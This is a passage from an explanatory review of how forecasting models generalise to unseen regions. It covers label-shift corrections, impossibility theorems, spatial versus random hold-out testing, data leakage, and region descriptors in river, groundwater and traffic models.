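so p is 0.2. The method then reweights the examples from A so that 20% of them are busy, and matches B's features to the reweighted examples. Tachet des Combes and colleagues modified DANN and two other methods in this way. All three improved, with the largest gains where the class proportions differed most.

The calculation assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in B as in A. If the model wrongly labelled 34% of B's quiet slots as busy, the unlabelled data would look the same even if B had no busy slots. The method therefore replaces one assumption about the target region with another, and checking either one requires labels from that region.

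Luo and Ren prove that, under label shift, features cannot match across regions both overall and for each outcome separately, except in special cases where the features for one outcome are a mixture of those for others. In the taxi example, if busy slots have the same features in both cities and so do quiet ones, a city with 80% busy slots can match a city with 20% overall only if busy and quiet slots also share the same features, which would make those features useless for forecasting.

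These repairs are mostly for outcomes that are classes, but demand forecasts are numbers. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) finds that label shift with numerical outcomes has been studied comparatively little. According to *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), most research on domain generalisation assumes that the distribution of outcomes does not change between regions. That is a poor assumption for cities with very different levels of demand.

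### Two cities with identical unlabelled data

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) avoids the problem with averages because it allows features that reveal the city. But checking whether those features predict outcomes the same way in the target region requires labels from that region.

Suppose rain in A raises the number of trips in a cell from 3 to 6. In a cell in B that would also have 3 trips without rain, rain might raise the number to 6 or lower it to 2, with the same weather records and maps in either case. A forecaster without trip counts from B has the same data in both cases, so it has to make the same forecast. Forecasting 4 misses by 2 trips in both, and any other forecast misses by more in one of them. No method without those counts can therefore guarantee an error below 2 trips in rainy slots.

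For the same reason, unlabelled data cannot determine the best joint error. One rule can forecast well for both A and the first version of B, but no rule based on the weather can forecast well for both A and the second version.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved general results of this kind for methods without target labels. They studied the assumptions that the inputs have similar distributions, that some single model works well in both regions, and that the regions differ only by covariate shift. If either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions do not guarantee success. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look the same in all the available inputs, yet importance weighting greatly improves the forecasts in one task and makes them much worse in the other.

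Assuming covariate shift is not enough to ensure that a forecaster generalises, because the target region may have inputs that the source region lacks, as in the earlier snow example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that, in such cases, no method trained on source data alone can guarantee a low target error.

Trip counts from rainy slots in B would show which version is real. The two versions differ by 4 trips, so if individual slots vary around their average with a standard deviation of 6, as in the earlier offset example, the average of 25 independent rainy counts identifies the right version about 95% of the time. If the versions differed by only 0.4 trips, the same accuracy would take 2,500 counts. Choosing between ready-made rules therefore takes more labels when their forecasts are closer together.

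### Using known invariances to save target labels

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues work out this trade-off for linear regression in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (June 2026). They ask how much it helps to know which features might predict the outcome in the same way in both regions.

A model's excess risk is the amount by which its mean squared error in the target region exceeds that of the best linear model there. Fitting a linear model with d features to target labels alone requires on the order of d/ε labels to bring the excess risk down to ε. Alternatively, one can use causal knowledge to list feature sets that might be invariant, then train one candidate model on each set using source data. Target labels are then needed only to tell good candidates from bad ones.

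If one candidate is close to the best possible model and the others are clearly worse, the number of target labels needed falls to the order of d log d and no longer depends on ε. With d = 20 features, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises d/ε from 2,000 to 20,000, but the number of labels needed to choose among the candidates stays the same. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the theorem does not specify the constant factors.

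"Clearly worse" means that a candidate's risk in the target region exceeds the best candidate's by at least about

log(number of candidates) / n

where n is the number of target labels. With 8 candidates and 100 labels, this margin is about 0.02, again ignoring constants. The obvious approach, picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels, may need a margin of the order of 1/√n instead of 1/n. Kostin and colleagues reach the smaller margin with a more careful procedure:

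1. Divide the target labels into two halves and train a model on the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate that differs from this model by more than chance would explain. If none remain, use the target-only model, which protects against negative transfer.
3. Use the second half to combine the remaining candidates into one model, discard the candidates that are far from it, and repeat until the list stops changing.

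For two candidates and unlimited source data, Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably pick the better one when n, the number of target labels, is smaller than about 1/margin. Even an algorithm that is free to output some other model has, in the worst case, a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least an eighth of the margin. They prove this only for two candidates, and whether longer lists require the logarithm is an open question. However, choosing the wrong one of two candidates adds no more than the margin to the risk.

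The saving in target labels also depends on two conditions.

**The source sample must be large.** The candidates are learned from source data, so they contain an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d / number of source examples). This error must be no larger than the margin, so the source sample must grow with the square of the target sample. With 20 features, 8 candidates and 100 target labels, that means about 46,000 source examples, ignoring constants. Taxi records from a large city could supply that many, but daily river records might not.

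**Covariate shift must be limited.** For every combination of features, take the ratio of its average squared value in the target region to that in the source region. The source sample has to grow in proportion to the largest of these ratios. If it rains in 10% of slots in A and 40% in B, the largest ratio is at least 4, so the theorem requires at least four times as much source data as it would without covariate shift. If it never rains in A, the theorem gives no guarantee.

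A small example in the same paper shows that invariant features are not always the best choice. The outcome has two causes and two consequences, and all four are available as inputs. In the target region, both causes and one consequence shift upwards by an amount t. A model that uses only the causes has a mean squared error of 1 for any t, and adding the unshifted consequence lowers it to 0.5. Both models are invariant. A model that uses all four inputs is not, and its error is

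1/3 + t²/9

With a shift of 0.5, this model has an error of 0.36 and beats both invariant models, but with a shift of 3 its error is 1.33, the highest of the three. It matches the better invariant model at a shift of about 1.2.

Source data alone would not show which model to use. If two source regions differ only in the first cause, their data contain no evidence about how the other inputs might shift. In that case, Kostin and colleagues find that IRM gives the same model as ordinary training on all four inputs. Invariant causal prediction, which keeps only the features shared by every feature set that passes an invariance test, selects just the first cause. The target error of both methods grows without limit as t grows.

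A target region that is very different from the source can need fewer labels for choosing among candidates than one that is moderately different. In simulations with eight candidates, four target labels were enough when the shift was large, because the unsuitable candidates' large errors made them easy to reject. When the shift was moderate, four labels were too few to choose well, and eight labels gave much better results.

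The theory assumes linear models and independent labels, so its results would be too optimistic for labels from successive half-hours in one city, which are correlated. Kostin and colleagues tested on real data from a laboratory light tunnel and from gene activity in cells, not from geographical regions. For the gene data, no set of features passed the invariance test, so they trained candidate models on all 512 possible sets, which required no causal knowledge.

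## How is accuracy in an unseen region measured, and what inflates it?

Measured accuracy in an unseen region depends heavily on which places researchers hold out. As with the American river basins, a site held out at random usually still has neighbours in the training data, whereas holding out a contiguous region removes those neighbours too.

*Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026) compares the two tests on American census tracts, which are roughly the size of a neighbourhood. The models predicted the percentage of census forms that households did not return. Their root mean squared error was about 3.9 to 4.1 percentage points when tracts were held out at random, and 5.0 to 5.1 when five contiguous regions were held out in turn. *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025) found a similar gap for fine-particle air pollution,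 where one model's error rose from 0.41 to 0.53. The models ranked much the same under both tests, so the random test distorted the size of the errors more than the order of the models.

The gap can be much larger. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) collects examples from ecology that use R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. For a global map of nematodes (small worms), R² was 0.46 with random hold-out and 0.19 with spatial hold-out. For forest biomass in central Africa, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the test.

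Flow in a river without a gauge is much easier to estimate if there is a gauge downstream than if the whole region has none. Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, estimated simulated river flows at upstream sites, with and without information from further downstream. The downstream information raised the median score by more than 60%.

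### Matching the test to the intended use

Holding out contiguous regions can also make a model look worse than it is. If gauges cover a country evenly and the forecasts are for places between them, this test makes the model predict farther from its training gauges than it ever will in use. Researchers disagree about which test should be standard, and Linnenbrink and colleagues argue that the choice depends on where the forecasts will be used.

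One proposed check compares the distances from test sites to their nearest training sites with the distances from places that need a forecast to their nearest training sites. If the test distances are mostly shorter, the score probably overstates accuracy, and if they are mostly longer, it probably understates it. In a simulation of forest mapping in the Amazon, random hold-out gave test distances that were too short unless the training sites were scattered randomly over the whole area. Spatial blocks gave test distances that were too long unless the forecasts were for a separate region.

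Their remedy is to choose the test groups so that the two sets of distances match. For a region absent from training, this means holding out whole regions that are about as far from the training data as the target region is. Even when the distances match, Linnenbrink and colleagues note that the relationships between inputs and outcomes may differ in a new region, a problem called conditional shift.

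### Training on one region of Japan

*Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* tests prediction when all the training rivers come from one place. Its method, HYPER, averages 43 simple hydrological models and trains a small network to correct the average. For a river without a gauge, one version copies the settings of the nearest gauged river, and another estimates them from the basin's physical attributes.

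In the remote-region test, Funato and Sawada set aside 17 of 87 Japanese basins for testing and trained on the remaining basins of one region at a time (Hokkaido, Tohoku, North Central, South Central or West). For comparison, they also trained on 15 basins drawn at random from across the country. They describe the loss of accuracy from training on a single region as marginal for most regions. They plot these results without stating the medians, but in other tests on the same 17 basins, the attribute version had a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.37 with 10 randomly chosen training basins, 0.48 with 20 and 0.58 with 70.

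The exceptions were mostly in the snowy north. The version that copies the nearest river did markedly worse when its training rivers came from Tohoku and, on one measure, when they came from Hokkaido. Training on rivers from the less snowy West caused no similar drop. Funato and Sawada conclude that training rivers from one region can be enough if they represent the target's climate and terrain.

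The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The training data come from one region, but the test does not exclude that region. The 17 test basins are spread over Japan, so some may lie inside or close to it, which may be one reason the loss looks so small. Scoring only the test basins outside the training region would make the result much easier to interpret.

Funato and Sawada also compared HYPER with an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences. When they held out all 87 basins in twelve groups, one group at a time, the LSTM scored 0.63 and HYPER 0.54. On the 17 fixed basins, with the other 70 for training, the LSTM scored 0.50 and HYPER 0.58. Changing the test basins and modestly cutting the training data therefore reversed which model scored higher. With 20 training basins, the LSTM's score fell to −0.61, far worse than always predicting the average flow. Part of HYPER's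 advantage may come from tuning, because they tuned its settings but used default values for the LSTM.

### Holding out samples, storms and places

*Fusing Earth observation embeddings and spaceborne terrain with meteorological forcing* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) applies three kinds of test to one model of flood depth. The model predicts depth from terrain, satellite data and the weather up to six hours before the flood peak. The study uses 5,689 high-water marks that surveyors recorded after 39 floods in the United States, plus 3,185 dry-weather samples from the same sites, with a depth of zero.

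| What the test holds out | Mean absolute error, all samples | Surveyed marks only |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.257 m | 0.392 m |
| Eleven whole floods | 0.386 m | 0.574 m |
| Parts of each watershed (four versions) | 0.356–0.374 m | 0.497–0.629 m |

When marks are split at random, marks from the same flood and neighbourhood appear in both training and test data. Holding out whole floods instead raised the model's error at surveyed marks by 46%, to 0.57 m, and the share of variation in depth that its predictions explained fell from 29% to 3%. Predicting the median training depth at every mark gave the same error, so for new floods the model's predictions gave no useful information about which marks would be deeper.

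The scores for all samples hide this failure. The model predicts the dry samples almost perfectly, with an error of 0.015 m in the random test, because the weather inputs show that no rain fell. It therefore still beats a constant forecast across all samples from the eleven new floods.

Neither of the harder tests isolates the effect of a new region. The test on held-out floods changes both the storm and the location, because many of those floods struck places far from the training data. The spatial tests hold out parts of watersheds but keep the other parts in training, so an entirely new watershed could be even harder to predict. Dividing the watersheds more finely, which puts test sites closer to training sites, did not consistently reduce the error.

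### Tuning, early stopping and too few regions

Early stopping, like choosing settings, can use target labels. A neural network is trained in many passes over its data, and researchers usually keep the version with the lowest error on a validation set. If the validation set comes from the target region, the choice of when to stop depends on that region's labels.

Reporting the lowest measured error among several saved versions of a model inflates its apparent accuracy, even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose ten versions each have a true error of 4 trips, and their measured errors vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest of the ten measured errors will be about 3.7 on average, which understates the true error by about 0.3 trips.

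The remedy is to use separate regions for training, validation and testing. With four cities, a researcher can train on two, choose the settings and stopping point on the third, and test on the fourth. Zhou and colleagues separated floods in this way, using 13 floods for validation and 11 others for testing. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that researchers with small datasets are often tempted to use the same held-out groups for both validation and testing. A reader can detect this problem by checking which data the researchers used to decide when to stop training.

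Testing in only a few regions also makes the estimated accuracy imprecise. If a forecaster's error rises by 5%, 10% and 30% in three unseen cities, the average increase is 15%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −18% to 48%. More trips from the same three cities would barely narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from differences between cities.

Published intervals often leave out the uncertainty that comes from differences between floods or regions. In the random test, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly resampled individual test samples and obtained a 95% interval of 0.233 to 0.280 m for the depth error. The error for new floods, 0.386 m, is far above that range because the interval reflects only the error expected on more samples from the same floods. Resampling whole floods would be a better guide to the error on new floods, and resampling whole regions would be a better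 guide to the error in unseen regions. Repeating the training with different random starting values does not capture these differences either, because it measures only how much the training varies.

### Loose measures and missing baselines

An accuracy measure is too loose if a useless forecast can score well on it. CROSS-Net's measure, the share of forecasts that miss by less than two trips, has this weakness where demand is close to zero. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found the same weakness when they scored daily rainfall forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the average miss by the typical change from one day to the next. About 73% of the days were dry, and the forecasting model scored 0.6398, the same as forecasting no rain at all. Yang and colleagues recommend checking that a measure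 changes when the model does.

An average or median over many basins can also hide a few dangerously wrong forecasts. Feng and colleagues warn that river models may occasionally produce "catastrophic results" in unseen regions, so studies need to report accuracy in the worst regions as well.

Comparing a forecaster with simple baselines shows whether its score is good. *Persistence* repeats the last observed value, and a *seasonal average* forecasts the usual value for that hour, weekday or time of year. Both need past observations from the target region. If there are none, an average from the source regions is a fair substitute. Comparing a specialised method with a *pooled model*, which is one ordinary model trained on all the source regions together, shows whether the method improves accuracy. Both models should have the same inputs and amount of tuning.

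One way to make the comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

If a model's average error in a new city is 2 trips, and repeating the last count gives an average error of 1.8, the model's skill is −0.11. A user would do better to repeat the last count, even if an error of 2 trips sounds small.

Zhou and colleagues show why a high score should be compared with a baseline's. They used their predictions to map flooding around Lumberton, North Carolina, from Hurricane Florence, which was not in the training data. They compared this map with one built from water levels surveyed at a set of marks, and scored agreement as the area flooded in both maps divided by the area flooded in either. The predicted map scored 0.85, while a map that assumed a depth of 0.50 m at every mark scored 0.86. The agreement came from the terrain and the method of filling in between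 the marks, so it was not evidence that the predictions were accurate.

### Has the model already seen the test region?

General forecasting models train on large public archives, and test data often come from the same archives. Leakage is direct when the training data include the test series itself, and indirect when they include related series from the same period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted financial series in many places at once. A model trained on some of those series has information about the others.

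Yang and colleagues used American rain gauges to try to measure how much direct leakage improves forecasts. They compared the Chronos models' forecasts for 299 stretches of record that were in the models' training files with forecasts for 300 stretches from neighbouring gauges that were not. The forecasts were slightly worse for the stretches in the training files. After an adjustment for how hard each stretch was to predict, any advantage from leakage was below 5.2% of the models' training loss. Resampling nearby gauges together, because they record the same storms, raised that limit to 5.7%.

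In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues added copies of chosen series to the training data. Most models forecast a copied series measurably better after training on it between 8 and 80 times, while one showed no effect after 320. The original Chronos training probably used each day of the rain records only about once, which may explain the small effect.

The rain-gauge result is weak evidence that the models would be accurate in unseen regions. The neighbouring gauges were in the same country and recorded many of the same storms, so the training data covered the regional weather for both groups. The comparison measures how much it helps to train on a particular gauge, but a claim about a new region requires knowing how much it helps to train on any data from that region. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding correlated series from the test period changed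 a small model's error by about 12% on average.

Training in two stages can also expose a model to data from places meant to be held out. Shams Eddin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, first train a river model on a simulated record of flow across Europe and then fine-tune it on real gauges. If a gauge were held out only from fine-tuning, the model would still have been trained on that river's simulated flow. In a separate test on catchments absent from training, their model reached an R² of 0.2, compared with −0.5 for a version that did not pass information downstream. An R² below zero means larger squared errors than always predicting the average.

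The surest way to keep test outcomes out of training is to forecast them before they happen, as *TS-Arena* (2025) does on a platform that registers forecasts in advance. A model tested this way may still have trained on the region's earlier records, so showing that the region is unseen also requires checking it against a list of the places in the training data.

### Predicting the loss without labels

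Some researchers try to estimate the loss of accuracy before collecting any labels. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) measures how much two datasets differ, partly by training a classifier to distinguish them. It then fits a regression that predicts accuracy from these measurements, using datasets on which the model's accuracy is known.

Zhang, Klemmer and colleagues, in *Predicting out-of-domain performance under geographic distribution shifts*, applied the idea to geography in 2025. A fuller version followed in April 2026, when Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *OT on the Map*, introduced a distance called GeoSpOT. For any two examples, such as photographs from two countries, it calculates

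cost = λ × difference in content + (1 − λ) × difference in location

where λ sets the balance between the two. The distance between the countries is the lowest total cost that optimal transport finds for pairing their examples. "Location" can mean distance on the globe, or the difference between features that a pretrained network computes from the coordinates.

To test the GeoSpOT distance, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier in each country, applied it in the others, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained in the target country. If the two reach 60% and 80%, for example, the relative loss is 25%. Losses tended to be larger at larger GeoSpOT distances. The best rank correlation between distance and loss, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order, ranged from 0.38 to 0.74 across four image and text datasets. For geographic distance, the range was only 0.17 to 0.42.

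The distance also helped to choose training data. When training was limited to 2,000 examples, classifiers trained on the countries that GeoSpOT ranked closest to the target did better than those trained on randomly chosen countries. This held for all three targets that Zhang and colleagues show: China, Brazil and the United States.

These correlations are too weak to replace a test in the target region, since the distance accounted for at most 56% of the variation in the loss. The experiments cover image and text classification, so they give no direct evidence about forecasts of traffic or river flow.

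The distance also does not use labels, so it does not reflect changes in how inputs lead to outcomes. GeoSpOT would give the same distance between cities A and B whether rain raised or lowered taxi demand in B, although a model trained in A might work well in one case and fail in the other. A large distance is therefore a useful warning, but a model may still fail when the distance is small.

### The minimum to look for

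Any claim that a forecaster works in new regions should come with:

1. **A whole region held out of every stage**, including pretraining, tuning and early stopping. Without this, the result may apply only to new sites or new periods.
2. **The distance from the test sites to the nearest training site**, and how it compares with the distance in the intended use.
3. **A full list of what the target region supplied**, including recent observations at forecast time.
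4. **A separate result for each held-out region**, including the worst, with uncertainty calculated across regions.
5. **Errors in the units of the outcome**, with separate figures for the cases that matter, such as flooded sites or busy map cells.
6. **Scores for simple baselines and a pooled model** on the same test, with the same inputs and tuning for the pooled model.

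## Can a description of the region replace its labels?

Feature matching and adversarial training try to remove information about the region. The opposite approach is to supply it. The model takes a region descriptor d, such as soil type, elevation or land use, along with the changing inputs x:

forecast = f(x, d)

A model trained on many regions, given a descriptor d of each region along with the inputs x, can learn how the response to x varies with d. To forecast for a new region, it needs that region's descriptor, which often comes from maps or satellite images, but no labels. This assumes that regions with the same descriptor respond to the same inputs in the same way.

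In the taxi example, suppose rain adds 3 trips per cell in city A, where 75% of trips are commutes. In a third city, C, 50% of trips are commutes and rain adds 1. A straight line through these two points gives

effect of rain = 8 × share of commutes − 3

In city B only 25% of trips are commutes, so the line correctly predicts that rain removes 1 trip. A model trained on A and C without the descriptor would have predicted that rain adds about 2 trips.

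This worked because the share of commutes was the right attribute, but data from two cities cannot show which attribute matters. If A has 12 railway stations and C has 8, the number of stations explains the difference between them equally well. If B also has 12, a line fitted to station counts predicts that rain adds 3 trips there.

### More regions or longer records?

However long its record, each region adds only one point to the relation between descriptor and behaviour. Suppose the true effects of rain scatter around the line with a standard deviation of τ, because no descriptor is complete. Suppose also that we estimate each city's effect from n independent rainy time slots, whose counts vary with a standard deviation of s. The variance of the fitted slope is then

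(τ² + s²/n) / Σ (d − average d)²

where the sum runs over the cities. With τ = 1 and s = 6, the top of this fraction is 2 for 36 rainy slots per city and 1.01 for 3,600. A hundred times as much data per city therefore halves the variance, and still more would barely reduce it. Doubling the number of cities, if they are equally varied, also halves the variance, and doubling it again halves it again.

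Describing regions with more attributes makes the shortage of regions worse. A linear rule with 27 attributes has 28 coefficients, so at least 28 regions are needed to determine it, and a neural network can fit far more complicated rules. The attribute version of the Japanese river model HYPER became much more accurate as the number of training basins grew.

A long descriptor also lets a model recognise each training region. Two basins are unlikely to share the same 27 numbers, so a network can use the numbers to identify each basin and learn a separate rule for it. It would then forecast its training regions very well without having learned how attributes affect behaviour, and only a test on new regions can reveal this.

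### The entity-aware LSTM

Rivers are the best test of descriptors, because hydrologists have long flow records from hundreds of basins and maps of their attributes. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, introduced a version of the LSTM built around such attributes. An LSTM has memory cells, which it updates each day:

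memory today = forget gate × memory yesterday + input gate × new information

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1. In an ordinary LSTM both gates change from day to day. In the entity-aware LSTM, the basin's fixed attributes alone set the input gate:

input gate = σ(W × attributes + b)

W and b are learned parameters, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The attributes therefore control how strongly each of the 256 memory cells responds to the weather in that basin, and basins with similar attributes use similar cells. Kratzert and colleagues also tried a simpler design that appends the attributes to each day's weather.

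They scored the forecasts by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − Σ (forecast − observed flow)² / Σ (observed flow − average flow)²

If a river's flow is 2, 4 and 12 units on three days, the average is 6 and the squared differences from it add up to 16 + 4 + 36 = 56. Forecasts of 3, 4 and 10 have squared errors that add up to 5, so the NSE is 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. An error of a given size lowers the NSE more on a steady river than on a variable one, because the steady river's squared differences from its average have a smaller sum.

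On 531 American basins, a single network had a median NSE of 0.59 without basin attributes, 0.71 with the entity-aware design and 0.73 with the attributes appended to its inputs. About 28 basins scored zero or less without attributes, compared with two or three with them. Most later studies have appended the attributes, which is the simpler design.

Kratzert and colleagues concluded that the attributes contain information about how basins respond to rain. But the network had been trained on data from all 531 basins, taken from another decade, so its scores would also have risen if it had used the attributes only to identify each basin.

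*Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, by Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues, also from 2019, tested LSTMs on basins that supplied no training data. The LSTMs outperformed a conventional hydrological model fitted separately to each basin using 15 years of local labels (flow records), with a median NSE of 0.69 compared with 0.64. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the descriptor and how much from the weather inputs and the better network.

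### Random numbers in place of attributes

*On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models* (Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda, 2024) tested the name-tag explanation on 108 groundwater wells in Germany. The network forecast each week's water level from a year of weather. One version used only the weather, and three others each added one type of descriptor: environmental attributes (geology, soil, terrain, land cover and climate), features calculated from the well's own past levels, or random integers from 0 to 9. The 108 wells supplied 160,415 training examples, but only 108 different descriptors.

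In the original test on held-out wells, a coding error attached descriptors to the wrong wells. The table therefore uses the new results for those wells from *Corrigendum to “On the challenges of global entity-aware deep learning models”* (Heudorfer, Liesch and Broda, 2025). The figures are average NSE scores.

| Descriptor | Wells used in training | Held-out wells |
|---|---|---|
| 18 environmental attributes | 0.82 | 0.71 |
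| 18 random integers | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 9 random integers | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 9 features from the well's own record | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For wells used in training, random integers were as useful as real environmental attributes such as geology and soil, because the network only had to tell the wells apart. For held-out wells, the network did slightly worse with the environmental attributes than with no descriptor, although the ranges across repeated training runs overlapped.

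Features calculated from a well's own record remained nearly as useful in held-out wells. But calculating them requires past water levels from the target, which are its labels, so the features cannot replace those labels. Heudorfer and colleagues make the same point about using such features in places without wells.

The test may understate how much attributes can help elsewhere. Weather largely controls the water level in these wells, so a model given only weather data already performed well. Heudorfer and colleagues also rescaled each well's levels by its own mean and spread, which left less for the attributes to explain. A forecast in metres for a place without a well would require estimates of both the mean and the spread.

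### How much do attributes add on unmonitored rivers?

Heudorfer, Gupta and Loritz ran a similar comparison on the 531 American basins in *Are Deep Learning Models in Hydrology Entity Aware?* (2025). They appended the descriptor to 15 daily weather inputs and held out a fifth of the basins at a time. One network received 27 standard attributes, another received only the means and standard deviations of its own weather inputs, and a third received no descriptor.

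In held-out basins, the network with the standard attributes had the highest median NSE (0.690) and the one without a descriptor had the lowest (0.639). The network with weather summaries did almost as well as the one with the standard attributes, even though the summaries added no new data. This suggests that much of what the attributes contribute is information about climate. Most of the advantage that each descriptor gave in basins used for training disappeared in held-out basins.

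The same paper also tested whether the network had learned how forests affect river flow. The test halved the forest cover in the descriptor for 63 basins and lowered two measures of vegetation density, without retraining the network. Field experiments have found that river flow increases after such a loss of forest. The predicted flow rose by 6.9% on average but fell in 43% of the basins, and only two of the five trained networks showed a significant rise.

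A model can fail this test and still forecast new regions well. Forests tend to grow in particular climates and soils, so a network can use forest cover as a sign of those conditions without learning the forest's separate effect. This works in a new basin where forest, climate and soil combine as they usually do, but is more likely to fail where the combination is unusual or people have cut down the forest.

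In their April 2026 preprint *Better data or better architecture?*, Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues tried to improve the descriptor on the same 531 basins by adding AlphaEarth embeddings. These are 64 numbers per location that a neural network computes mainly from satellite images.

| Descriptor | Median NSE in held-out basins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.634 |
| Coordinates | 0.664 |
| Satellite reflectance | 0.668 |
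| Weather summaries | 0.673 |
| Elevation and basin area | 0.678 |
| 27 standard attributes | 0.696 |
| AlphaEarth embeddings | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth, elevation and area, weather summaries and coordinates | 0.718 |
| The same, with an extra input layer in the network | 0.721 |

A comparable network scores about 0.80 in basins that supplied training data. The standard attributes closed a little over a third of the gap between the score with no descriptor and this score with labels, and the best combination closed about half. These shares are approximate because the studies calculated their scores in slightly different ways. The improvement from 0.696 to 0.721 is also uncertain, since it was statistically significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level.

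Coordinates alone gave about half the benefit of the 27 attributes. They let a network treat a basin like its neighbours, though they contain no direct information about soil or vegetation. Neither study describes grouping the held-out basins by location, so most of these basins probably had neighbours in the training data. If a whole region were missing from training, its coordinates would lie in a part of the map where the network had seen no examples.

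The groundwater and river results differ on whether attributes help at all in new places. Heudorfer and colleagues suggest this is because the river study had a better network design and far more sites, and because underground conditions are harder to measure than surface ones. The river studies differ mostly in interpretation. An increase from 0.634 to 0.696 removes about 17% of the squared error in the median basin. That gain is small compared with what labels add, but it requires no new data collection where maps already exist, and the 2025 study recommends using all the attributes.

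### A physical model on three continents

Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, uses attributes to set the parameters of a physical model. The model, CaRT+, was published in November. It follows water through eleven stores, including snow, soil and groundwater, and conserves it at every step. Each catchment, the area that drains to a gauge, has 35 parameters, such as how quickly its groundwater drains. A small neural network computes them from 21 attributes in Britain and 27 in the United States and Australia:

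flow = physical model(weather, parameters(d))

Xia developed the structure on British and American data, using AI agents to find errors and test refinements. On each continent, Xia held out about a tenth of the catchments, trained the model on data from 1989 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2011 to 2019. The table compares the model's median NSE on the held-out catchments with that of two LSTMs given the same inputs.

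| Held-out catchments | CaRT+ | LSTM | Entity-aware LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (64) | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.714 |
| United States (68) | 0.674 | 0.719 | 0.722 |
| Australia (56) | 0.614 | 0.692 | 0.681 |

In catchments that supplied training data, CaRT+ scored 0.863, 0.765 and 0.778, within 0.02 of the ordinary LSTM on every continent. Its lead in median score in the held-out British catchments is less secure than it looks, because when Xia compared the models catchment by catchment, the median difference from the LSTM was −0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.010. In Australia, CaRT+ was clearly behind the LSTM, by 0.037.

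The Australian test shows that the physical structure can work on a continent where it was not developed. But Xia trained a separate attribute network for each continent, so the model still learned from Australian flow records how Australian attributes relate to its parameters. The study does not test forecasts for a continent with no labels in the training data.

The attributes did not show how much rain some basins lose to evaporation and underground drainage. CaRT+ scored below zero in nine of the held-out American basins. In the median one, only 10% of the rain reached the gauge, compared with 18% in the monitored basins with the most similar attributes. Because CaRT+ conserves water, it predicted that the surplus would flow down the river. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, where water escapes into porous rock, CaRT+ predicted 2.7 times the observed volume and the LSTM predicted 1.5 times.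 Even a short flow record would have shown that the predictions were wrong.

Xia finds a second problem, which is that the attribute network produces only one set of parameters even when the attributes fit several. Suppose a catchment's attributes are equally consistent with a flood peak of 10 units on Monday and with the same peak on Tuesday instead. A model that puts the whole peak on one day has a total squared error of 0 if the day is right and 200 if it is wrong, which averages 100. Forecasting 5 units on both days gives an error of 50 whichever day the peak comes. An LSTM can learn to make this compromise, but a physical model with one set of parameters produces a single sharp peak.

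Xia added random noise to the attributes, ran CaRT+ 32 times and averaged the flows to produce a similar compromise. With a noise level of half a standard deviation, the median NSE in held-out catchments rose from 0.674 to 0.704 in the United States and from 0.614 to 0.708 in Australia. The median fell slightly in both countries for catchments with training data, because their flow records had already determined the parameters well. Xia compared noise levels on the held-out catchments themselves, so the best results partly depend on their labels. A user without those labels would have to choose the level by treating some training basins as unmonitored. Averaging did little for the worst failures, and six of the nine basins kept a negative NSE at every noise level.

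### Areas without traffic sensors

Traffic researchers have fewer separate regions to learn from, because many datasets cover one city or road network. They often work on an easier problem, in which the area without sensors adjoins one that has them. Su, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial-temporal Forecasting for Regions without Observations*, designed STSM for this case. It creates practice targets by hiding parts of the monitored area:

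1. Compare monitored locations with the target area by their local features, roads and distance from it. The more similar a location is, the more likely STSM is to hide it.
2. Hide each chosen location together with its neighbours, so that the gap is a continuous area like the real target.
3. Fill the gap with weighted averages of the remaining sensors, giving nearer sensors more weight.
4. Train the network to forecast the hidden readings.

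The weights in step 3 are proportional to 1/distance. If the only two sensors are 1 km and 3 km away and read 60 and 40 km/h, they get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate is 55 km/h. STSM fills in the real target area the same way when it makes forecasts.

Su, Qi and colleagues call this selective masking. It uses the descriptor to choose training examples, much as importance weighting does, and has the same weakness. If two districts have similar roads and shops but different traffic, STSM trains on a misleading example, and without sensors in the target nobody would notice. The choice of examples also depends on the target, so a new target area requires new training. Su and colleagues report that STSM had lower errors than adapted versions of earlier methods for both traffic and air pollution.

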